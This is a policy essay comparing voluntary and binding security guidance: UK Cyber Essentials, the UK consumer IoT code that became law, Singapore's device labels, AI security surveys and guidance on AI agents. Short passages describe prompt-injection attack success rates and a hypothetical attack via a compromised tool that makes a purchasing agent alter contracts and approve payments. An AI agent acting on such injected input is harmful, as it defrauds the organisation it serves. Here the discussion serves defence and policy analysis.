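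Small firms that face no such requirement have less reason to join. Only 17% of businesses recognised the scheme's name in the latest survey, and those that did may have expected it to save them little. The government estimates that a significant attack costs £195,000 on average. By the earlier rule for worthwhile spending, a £320 certificate pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such a loss by 0.16 percentage points. But among businesses that had noticed an attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% of those businesses put it at £4,000 or less. An owner who expects to lose £4,000 at worst would need a reduction of eight percentage points, before counting the work of meeting the scheme's requirements.

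Joseph Jarnecki of the defence think tank RUSI, quoted in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, criticised the government for offering incentives without any "sticks". He also doubted that making the scheme compulsory for everyone would justify the cost of enforcement. Requirements in contracts avoid most of this cost because the buyer does the checking, but they reach only firms whose customers insist on certification, which leaves out businesses such as hairdressers and cafés.

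The government has tried a lower price for such businesses. Since 3 November 2026, small and medium-sized firms have been able to get the basic certificate at a 75% discount, for between £80 and £125 plus tax, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The government announced the discount together with the free certificates for suppliers of companies that signed its pledge. If uptake rises in 2027, officials will need to record which offer each new applicant used to tell whether the lower price or customers' influence caused the increase.

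## Consumer connected devices, from voluntary code to law

Cyber Essentials is still voluntary for most firms after 12 years. The UK's 2018 code for internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras, toys and door locks, was also voluntary at first, but part of it became law five and a half years later. Like the AI code, it went from the government to ETSI and became a European standard.

### Who wrote the code

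In 2016, malware called Mirai took over cameras and routers by trying a list of common factory passwords. That October, attackers used the infected devices to flood Dyn, a company whose servers help browsers find websites, and Twitter, PayPal and Netflix went offline. DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the impact assessment for the later law, cites an estimate that the devices' owners paid about $115,000 in total for extra electricity and data. Dyn counted about 100,000 devices, so the average loss was just over a dollar per device, which gave owners little reason to demand safer ones.

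The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which handled cyber security policy at the time, began a review that December, set up an expert group and consulted more than 100 firms, academics, retailers and consumer bodies. David Rogers, who runs the security company Copper Horse, wrote the draft code with DCMS and describes the work in *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*. (IoT, the "internet of things", is the industry's name for connected devices.) The NCSC and the data protection regulator commented on the text. An industry specialist therefore helped write the code itself from the start, whereas DSIT had Sotiropoulos write only the guide to its AI code.

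DCMS published the draft in March 2018, took comments for seven weeks and issued the final code in October. The *Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT* (2018), from an industry body called the IoT Security Foundation, matched each draft guideline to the foundation's existing, more detailed requirements.

DCMS's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) has 13 guidelines, such as encrypting communications, closing unused network ports and letting people delete their data. It gives priority to three: no default passwords, a public contact for reporting security flaws, and software updates. The NCSC argued that the other ten would make little difference to a device if nobody could report its flaws and its owner did not know whether it still received updates.

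DCMS and the NCSC then took the code to ETSI, which published a technical specification in February 2019 and the European standard EN 303 645 in June 2020. The standard gives more guidance than the specification and is easier to test products against.

### Why the government stopped relying on volunteers

DCMS had preferred to let the market solve the problem. By 2021 it had concluded that the market would not, and the main figures in its impact assessment are stark:

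- Only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code.
- The consumer group Which? found default passwords in 9.9% of 253 products it examined between October 2019 and January 2021.
- Clear information on how long updates would last was available for four of those products (1.6%).
- Only 18.9% of manufacturers in a worldwide survey had a policy for receiving reports of flaws.

DCMS attributed these results to buyers' ignorance and harm to third parties, the two market failures that Anderson and Moore describe. Advice to consumers had not helped much either, since only one in five checked their devices for default passwords. The UK's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) adds that an internationally accepted standard now existed and could be enforced.

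DCMS estimated the net benefit over ten years at £3.7 million for a voluntary label, £1.1 billion for a compulsory one and £6.8 billion for a law. These totals depend heavily on its assumptions that meeting the three priority guidelines would halve cyber crime against the devices' users, and that only the three manufacturers that had pledged to follow the code, 1.8% of an estimated 170, would adopt a voluntary label. A count of pledges must understate compliance, because a firm can follow a code without announcing it.

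For its pessimistic case, DCMS assumed that 0.27% of new products met all three guidelines. Multiplying the shares that met each one gives the same figure:

0.901 × 0.189 × 0.016 ≈ 0.0027

Multiplying the shares is accurate only if the three measures are unrelated, but a manufacturer careful enough to publish an update period probably avoids default passwords too. The true share could have been as high as 1.6%, the lowest of the three individual shares, which is still very few products more than two years after the code came out.

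#### Industry's arguments

The industry argued for a voluntary code mainly on the grounds of flexibility. In *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, Lipner welcomed guidelines that describe outcomes and leave firms free to innovate. Lipner heads SAFECode, an industry association for secure software development, which had contributed its own guidance to the code. DCMS accepted part of this argument, warning in the code that detailed rules on encryption could quickly become obsolete. DCMS also expected the move to a law to cost firms about £170 million, partly because shops would have to throw away stock that did not comply.

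Flexibility is a weak argument against requiring the three priority measures, though, since new technology is unlikely to make it sensible to give every camera the same password. Some of the industry wanted legal requirements. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reports that the IoT Security Foundation supported them, and ITPro's *Practicality of UK government's cyber bill criticised by industry experts* found that the industry generally welcomed the bill, though some experts called its scope "basic". Firms that already pay for security have a commercial reason to want their cheaper competitors to pay for it too.

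### What became compulsory

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. The requirements are in regulations made under the Act in 2023, so ministers can change them without a new Act. The requirements took effect on 29 April 2024, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024). Importers and retailers also have duties, which matters when a manufacturer is abroad and hard to reach.

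| Subject | Code of 2018 | Law from April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Every device has a unique password | Every device has a unique password, or the user sets one |
| Reporting flaws | The firm publishes a contact and acts on reports "in a timely manner" | The manufacturer publishes a contact and states when people who report a flaw will get an acknowledgement and updates |
| Software updates | The firm supplies timely updates and publishes how long it will do so | The manufacturer publishes how long it will supply security updates |

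The law does not fully cover even the three priority guidelines. It doesn't set a minimum length for the update period, so a manufacturer can comply by publishing a short one. The other ten guidelines remain voluntary.

The law also exempts many products, including electric vehicle chargers, medical devices, certain smart meters and computers (Arnold & Porter, 2024). The government proposed in 2020 to cover all conventional computers, but after consultation it left out laptops and desktops because their manufacturers would find it unusually hard to comply.

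### The yearly survey of manufacturers

Copper Horse has checked every year since 2018 whether manufacturers give security researchers a way to report flaws. The IoT Security Foundation publishes the results. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) is the latest report. Copper Horse takes manufacturers' names from the best-seller lists of popular retailers around the world, then looks online for a reporting policy. The sample grew from an initial 332 manufacturers to 491 in 2025. Rogers, who drafted the code, is a co-author and so also helps to measure its adoption. This is less of a problem than it might be, because the data are public and anyone can look up the policies.

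| Year | Manufacturers with a reporting policy | Steps towards the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Draft code in March, final code in October |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI specification in February, first consultation on a law in May |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Plans for a law announced early in the year, EN 303 645 in June |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Government confirms in April that it will legislate |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed |
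| 2023 | 24.0% | Detailed regulations made |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Law in force from 29 April |
| 2025 | 40.5% | First full year under the law |

The dip in 2023 came when Copper Horse greatly enlarged the sample. Newly added manufacturers tend to lower the average. For example, only 16 of the 68 added in 2025 had a policy.

#### Did the law cause the rise?

The headline series has no clear break when the law took effect. The share jumped by 11.6 percentage points in 2024, but much of that made up for the previous year's dip. From 2022 to 2024 the share rose by an average of 4.2 points a year, almost the same as the 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. The larger sample may hide some acceleration.

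Panesar and colleagues provide better evidence with a stricter test, counting the manufacturers whose policy states when a researcher can expect a reply, as UK law requires. That share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. EN 303 645 had specified the same information since 2020 without comparable results. Some recent policies also mention the Act by name or appear in the legal section of a company's website, where security researchers would be unlikely to look. The law very probably led these manufacturers to publish their policies.

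The effect of the code is harder to judge. The series starts in the year the code came out, so it can't show whether the share was already rising. There is also no good control group, because an American company that puts a policy on its website for British customers also raises the American figure. Manufacturers may also have acted in anticipation of similar rules that other governments were preparing. Between 2024 and 2025 the share rose by 7.6 points among manufacturers based in North America and 6.7 in Europe, but by only 0.5 in Asia, although companies from all three regions can sell in Britain.

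The survey also counts tiny and giant brands equally, so the 40.5% figure greatly understates how likely buyers in British shops are to come across a manufacturer with a policy. At the four UK retailers where Copper Horse checked 15 leading manufacturers in both years, 44 of the 60 entries had a policy in 2024 and 54 in 2025. Most of the remaining problem is among obscure sellers. Walmart's website, for example, offered a vehicle tracker with no brand name, so a researcher who found a flaw in it would not know whom to tell.

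Customers' demands can lead many manufacturers to adopt a policy even without a consumer law. In a separate group of 48 manufacturers that sell connected devices to businesses, 44 had one. Business buyers, unlike a family buying a baby monitor, often have specialists who ask about security.

Manufacturers that have a policy can still be slow to handle reports. The barbecue manufacturer Weber seems to have adopted its policy because of the Act, but it handled only 33% of reports within the times recommended by the platform that receives them. The fitness company Peloton handled 11% within those times. Some of these reports may have concerned flaws that take a long time to investigate. The survey does not measure whether manufacturers fix flaws or whether attackers take over fewer devices.

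### Singapore's labels

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which CSA launched in October 2020, shows buyers how secure a device is by giving it one to four asterisks. Level 1 is much like the UK law, requiring unique default passwords, software updates and a way to report flaws. Level 2 adds measures such as secure storage and communication. Manufacturers themselves declare that their products meet these two levels. For the higher levels, approved laboratories analyse the software and try to break into the device, as a CSA official explains in an interview with Cybersecurity Magazine. A label is valid for as long as the manufacturer supplies security updates, up to three years, according to The Straits Times' *Four levels of rating* (2020).

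The scheme is voluntary except for home routers, which must have at least Level 1. Routers connect whole households to the internet, and attackers use infected ones against other people. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced in *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) that the minimum would rise to Level 2 by the end of 2027. This will add requirements but no laboratory test. The ministry is also considering compulsory labels for internet-connected cameras.

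#### Uptake and buyers' choices

The scheme started with four labelled products in December 2020 and had 870 by mid-February 2026. Part of this growth is due to the rule on routers. The Atlantic Council (2022) examined the first 176 labels and found that 148 were at Level 1 and many were for routers. The total doesn't show the rate of uptake, because CSA has not published the share of connected products on sale that have a label.

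In experiments, labels influence choices. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) found that participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they were willing to pay as much for security as for extra functions. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) compared a graded shield, similar in principle to Singapore's asterisks, with labels that give an expiry date. The shield had the largest effect on choices, even though participants understood the expiry dates better.

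These participants were not buying devices for their homes, and the Australian report, *Stay Smart*, recommends a trial with a retailer to observe real purchases. Evidence from Singapore is thinner. OpenGov Asia reports a survey in which half of adults knew of the scheme and half would consider buying labelled devices, but such answers are a poor guide to what people buy. In a later survey by CSA (2025), 47% of device owners had changed their default passwords, up from 38% two years earlier. More than half still used the manufacturer's passwords, which is a good argument for making passwords secure at the factory.

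CSA also hopes to see fewer infected devices as labels spread. An international operation against a network of hijacked devices found about 2,700 of the devices in Singapore. A single count cannot show whether infections are falling, and CSA has not said how many of those devices had a label.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An outsider can check compliance with all three of the UK's device rules without the manufacturer's help. An inspector can look for the reporting policy and update period on the manufacturer's website, and can buy two cameras of the same model to see whether they share a password. The results hold for every camera of that model until the manufacturer changes something.

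Resistance to prompt injection has no such yes-or-no answer. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 independent attacks on an AI agent and all fail. A success rate of 0.3% would still produce this result about 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. Even this limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A stronger attacker can raise the success rate from near zero to above 50%, as the results for Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

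Responsibility for an AI agent's security is also harder to assign. A camera's manufacturer sets its password, so the law can hold that company to account. The agent's security also depends on the tools and data that its owner connects to it later, so two owners of the same agent can face very different risks. Test results can also become out of date when the supplier changes the model.

Some parts of the AI code resemble the device rules. Anyone can check whether a developer publishes a contact for reporting flaws or releases hashes with its models. An auditor with access to an owner's systems could also check whether an email assistant can send files outside the company. Legislators who want enforceable AI rules could start with these provisions, and require limits on what an agent may do instead of proof that nobody can trick it. But a law with only easily checked provisions would leave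 out much of what protects an AI system, and companies might treat complying with it as enough.

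## How the cases compare and what surveys show

Anyone can go online and count how many device manufacturers publish a policy for reporting flaws. Most of the AI documents have no comparable figure.

| Case | Who drafted it | How firms took part | How specific it is | Who checks | What rewards adoption | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's guidelines and addendum | CSA | Work on the drafts, public consultation | Two principles, a four-step method and a choice of controls | Nobody | Nothing formal | None published |
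| UK AI code and European standard | DSIT, then ETSI | Consultation, a commissioned guide, ETSI membership | 72 items, 49 with duties that are mandatory for a firm claiming conformity | The firm itself, or an assessor it hires | A claim of conformity to show buyers | None published |
| NIST's AI profile and overlays | NIST, with MITRE on the profile | Workshops and comments | Outcomes in the profile, controls in the overlays | Nobody | Nothing yet, though contracts could later name them | None, as both are unfinished |
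| CISA's incident playbook | CISA and its partners | Two exercises | A checklist for reports | Nobody | Possible warnings and advice from CISA | None published |
| Cyber Essentials | UK officials | Suggestions for controls, help with the certificate | Five controls | An assessor, plus a tester for the higher level | Some government contracts, free insurance for smaller firms | 3% to 5% of businesses |
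| UK code for connected devices | DCMS and an industry specialist | Expert group, consultation | 13 guidelines, three of them now partly law | Nobody until 2024, now the government for the legal requirements | Legal access to the UK market | 40.5% of surveyed manufacturers have a reporting policy |

Only the two older schemes have uptake figures, and their measures are also the easiest to check. Checking a firm against the European standard's 72 items takes far more work, and many of the items require judgement.

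Rewards probably affect uptake more than how firms took part in drafting. An industry specialist helped write the device code from the start, yet four years later nearly three quarters of the surveyed manufacturers had no reporting policy. Industry had less say over the five controls of Cyber Essentials, but the certificate helps firms win government contracts, which is the most common reason they apply. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the schemes differ in age and cost.

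Large customers could eventually provide a similar reward for following the AI documents. In DSIT's 2025/26 survey, 41% of large businesses required their suppliers to hold a security certificate or accreditation, up from 21% a year earlier. Only 155 large businesses took part, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Among businesses of all sizes, 11% did.

### How many organisations secure their AI

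DSIT added questions on AI to its survey that year. It found that 21% of UK businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of the businesses in these three groups, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

The 24% covers firms that use AI and firms that are only thinking about it. A firm without any AI tools has little to protect yet, so the share among actual users may be higher. But even if every business with such practices had already adopted AI, the share of adopters with practices would be only

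0.24 × 0.31 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 0.35

At least 65% of the UK businesses with AI tools therefore reported no security practices for them.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports much more favourable survey results. It found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once.

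#### Why the figures differ

Both surveys took place in the second half of 2025, so timing does not explain the gap, but their samples are very different. DSIT drew a random sample of 2,112 businesses, of which 1,154 had fewer than ten employees, and weighted the answers to match the UK business population. The World Economic Forum had 804 qualified respondents from 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives, and does not describe a random sample. An organisation with a head of information security is much more likely to have formal security processes than a business with a handful of staff. The Forum also uses "small" for employers with up to 1,000 staff, while DSIT counts a business with 250 as large.

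Organisation size alone could produce a gap like this. In DSIT's survey, 72% of large businesses had carried out a cyber security risk assessment, compared with 30% of all businesses. That 42-point gap is close to the 40-point gap between 64% and 24%.

The surveys also asked different questions. The World Economic Forum asked about a check before deployment, which an organisation could satisfy by sending the vendor a questionnaire. DSIT asked about practices for managing the risks of using AI, which suggests a more continuous effort. The Forum's figure falls to 40% if it includes only organisations that review periodically.

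#### Whether the rise is real

The share rose from 37% to 64% between two surveys of different groups of people. The earlier survey, in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), had only 321 qualified respondents. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference of 27 percentage points between random samples of these sizes, but a change in who answered could explain some of it.

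Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of organisations with a strong security team assess their AI tools and 30% of the others do. For the overall figure to rise from 37% to 64% without any organisation changing its behaviour, the share of the sample with strong teams would have to rise from about 18% to 85%. Such a large shift is unlikely, so part of the increase is probably real.

#### What the surveys show about guidance

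The surveys don't show whether guidance led anyone to secure their AI, because they didn't ask which AI guidelines respondents followed and didn't include a similar group without access to guidance. Fear could explain much of the increase in the Forum's survey, since 87% of its respondents considered AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025.

DSIT did ask about government guidance on cyber security in general. When interviewers read out a list, 58% of businesses recalled at least one item, and 38% of those, or about 22% of all businesses, said they had changed something as a result. Among the businesses that recalled an item, 46% had done nothing, up from 39% the year before.

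Some respondents may have claimed to know documents they had never seen. DSIT's Software Security Code of Practice, to which the AI code is an addendum, came out in May 2025, three months before the interviews began. 22% of businesses said they had heard of it, more than the 17% who recognised Cyber Essentials, which had been around for 11 years. The survey's list did not include the AI code. DSIT could add it to the next survey along with the name of an invented code, and use the share of respondents who claim to recognise the invented one to correct the other figures.

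### What AI companies did about their own promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 technology companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

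The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The three indicators for this commitment were security measures for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, and each met two of the three indicators.

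A zero means the team found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues also accept that the commitment fits some signatories badly, because those companies mostly do not develop models. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the weights were poorly protected.

Secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for the results on reporting flaws. The companies had promised to encourage outsiders to find vulnerabilities, for example by paying rewards, but eight companies scored zero and the average was 34%. Such a programme works only if outsiders know about it, so a lack of public evidence probably means that the company had no effective programme. The yearly survey of device manufacturers relies on the same reasoning.

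The study has no figures from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether they changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a selection effect, in which the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they have done and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 gives the government a chance to ask for such reports.

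### Guidance from governments or industry alone

The six-agency guidance on AI agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, shows that governments can write detailed guidance without companies as co-authors. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers five groups of risks and recommends more than 100 practices. Some are very specific, such as preventing an agent from changing its own permissions and having a person review any request to delete logs.

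The agencies do not rank the practices, however, and some of their advice is hard to reconcile. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but also recommend that several agents and a person approve any high-stakes action. An organisation that follows the first recommendation has little use for the second. The agencies may expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than advised, but they do not say so.

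Their examples also differ from Singapore's. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only at installation. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The example illustrates well why excessive permissions are dangerous, but it ends with the damage, whereas CSA's use cases start with a working system and guide the owner through choosing its controls.

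Industry also publishes guidance without governments. OWASP's volunteers maintain lists of risks, and the Coalition for Secure AI, which technology companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2024, produces technical advice. These groups can draw on their members' engineers and do not need a minister's approval. But many of their members sell AI or security products, so a buyer who wants an independent view may reasonably give their advice less weight.

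Governments give authority to industry's lists by citing them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend OWASP's material and MITRE's ATLAS for working out which attacks to expect. They also warn that OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. But industry had already started to fill that gap, as their reading list includes a newer OWASP list of the ten main risks for agents.

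Joint writing seems to give guidelines more authority but take longer. CSA and DSIT each took about eight months to turn a public draft into a final text, while three US agencies published practices for testing agents about three months after the first disclosures of July 2026. The comparison is rough, because the documents differ in length and nobody knows when the agencies began writing. A jointly written text has a government's backing and some evidence that firms consider its measures workable. The British code also became a European standard. The gain in detail is smaller, mainly worked examples and clearer explanations.

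### Objections to joint writing

#### Vendors' influence

Firms that help to write a guideline can push it towards what they sell. CrowdStrike did so openly when it asked CSA to encourage unified security data layers, which it sells. In the same response, it asked CSA to connect the addendum with the use of AI for defence, so that the controls would not hold back defensive agents, which it also sells. But vendors can also make good proposals. CrowdStrike suggested that CSA highlight a baseline subset of the controls, with an optional "enhanced" tier for systems with more autonomy and impact. This would give system owners the minimum that the Companion Guide lacks, and small firms would benefit most.

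There is no clear sign that firms have weakened the texts overall. DSIT relaxed some duties after its consultation and tightened others, and officials had the final say over every government text. Omissions are harder to detect. Comparing DSIT's draft and final codes would not reveal that it had dropped a disclosure form for developers, because the form was in neither. The public knows about the form only because DSIT published the options it had rejected, which CSA and NIST could easily do too.

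#### Absent small users

The organisations that help write AI guidelines, including the 2023 international guidelines, mostly build or sell the technology. Small businesses told DSIT's interviewers that guidance seemed to be for larger organisations with more complicated systems. One owner wanted "a really simple" guide to what a small business should think about. Simple guides already exist, but only 13% of micro and small businesses had heard of the NCSC's guide for them.

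Inviting more shopkeepers to workshops would probably not help much, since few have the time or knowledge to discuss data poisoning. Officials could reach them more easily through their IT suppliers. Without prompting, 27% of businesses named outside consultants or IT providers as a source of advice, and 1% named the NCSC. Among small businesses, 64% had an external cyber security provider. Having one provider apply a guideline to its 200 customers does more than sending each customer a leaflet, so the drafters should make sure that providers take part.

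But good advice does not always change what a business buys. A manager at a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer told the interviewers that the company had adopted customer management software even though the manager had pointed out that it did not support multi-factor authentication, a second check in addition to a password.

#### Overlapping documents

A bank in Singapore that wants to use agents to sign up clients has guidance from several agencies to consider. IMDA updated its governance framework for agents on 20 May 2026 after consulting more than 60 organisations, according to Global Biz Outlook's *Singapore Strengthens AI Governance with New Agentic AI Framework Update* (2026). CSA's addendum followed in June, and IMDA's testing guide, reported by AsiaOne, in October. On 6 November, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026), IMDA and the Government Technology Agency issued a joint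 advisory on personal AI agents, which the bank's employees may also use. The country's financial regulator has its own guidelines on AI risk and plans to consult in 2027 on additions for agents, according to Tan's *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (2026).

Much of this overlap is harmless. The documents have different purposes, and a bank that reads in three places that it should limit an agent's permissions loses only some time. Contradictions are more serious. The six agencies advise against using agents for sensitive tasks, while CSA, which is not one of the six, uses client onboarding as an example, even though it requires agents to handle identity documents. A bank with branches in Singapore and London could follow one text and disregard the other. The agencies should at least explain where their advice differs, because a bank's compliance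 staff cannot settle the question.

#### Texts that age quickly

CSA and NIST try to keep their guidance current by separating stable principles from advice they can revise more often, which helps only if they revise it. Less than four months after CSA published its addendum, Singapore's government said it was reviewing how to adapt its existing frameworks to agents' greater autonomy, as Tan reports. In the meantime, the breach of Australia's health database had come to light, and Singapore's members of parliament wanted to know whether the country was ready.

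How fast advice ages depends on what it covers. A list of phrases to filter out may be useless within weeks, while advice to limit what an agent can do will last much longer. The six agencies give the second kind of advice when they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Drafters can therefore keep the main text current for longer by using it for measures that limit damage and putting measures that detect particular attacks in an annex.

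### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

Nobody yet knows which combination of measures best protects an AI agent, and this is the best argument for voluntary guidance. A legislator in 2024 might well have required filters for known attack phrases. Companies would then have spent money on a weak defence, and inspectors would have checked for it. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance lets companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than the lowest legal risk, and use the same methods in countries with different laws. Engineers may also be franker with officials about what goes wrong if their answers cannot lead to penalties, and writing guidelines jointly depends on this frankness.

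Supporters of binding rules first point to people harmed by security measures they did not choose and cannot inspect, such as a customer whose address leaks from a shop's chatbot. Careless firms can ignore a guideline that careful firms need little persuasion to adopt. Wide coverage can also matter more than strong measures. By the calculation used for Cyber Essentials, a rule that 90% of firms obeyed would prevent 9% of all insurance claims if it stopped a tenth of the claims at each of those firms. At its present coverage, the certificate could prevent only about half as many, even if it caused the insurer's entire 92% difference in claims.

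Wang and colleagues add that even well-meaning companies may fail to keep a voluntary commitment if it depends on their suppliers, because voluntary measures rarely change a whole market. A public promise can also give the impression of progress when a company has changed nothing.

Uncertainty about future law can also delay the use of AI. Some organisations told DSIT's interviewers that they were waiting for stronger regulation before exploring AI. A large travel business wanted the government to set a standard framework for AI. The interviews took place in October and November 2025, at least eight months after DSIT published its code, so the business either did not know about the code or did not think it was enough.

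Most AI laws and voluntary schemes are so new that there is little direct evidence to settle the argument. The history of connected devices shows that a law can spread a simple measure, but not that a law could make AI agents resist prompt injection. Flexibility is a good reason to let each firm choose its filters and tests, but not to make permission limits or logs optional, since these will still be useful when the models change. The case for requiring them is strongest where a failure would mainly hurt people outside the firm.

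Governments can set stricter rules for some businesses than for others. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reports that the government is considering stricter protections for the riskiest uses. Singapore's sector regulators already work with operators of critical services to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not", according to Tan's report. Unlike a furniture shop, a bank or hospital has a regulator with inspectors and specialist knowledge, so rules for these sectors could be stricter and more specific than a general law. They would reach a bank's AI suppliers only if the regulator also had powers over suppliers or made the bank put the requirements in its contracts.
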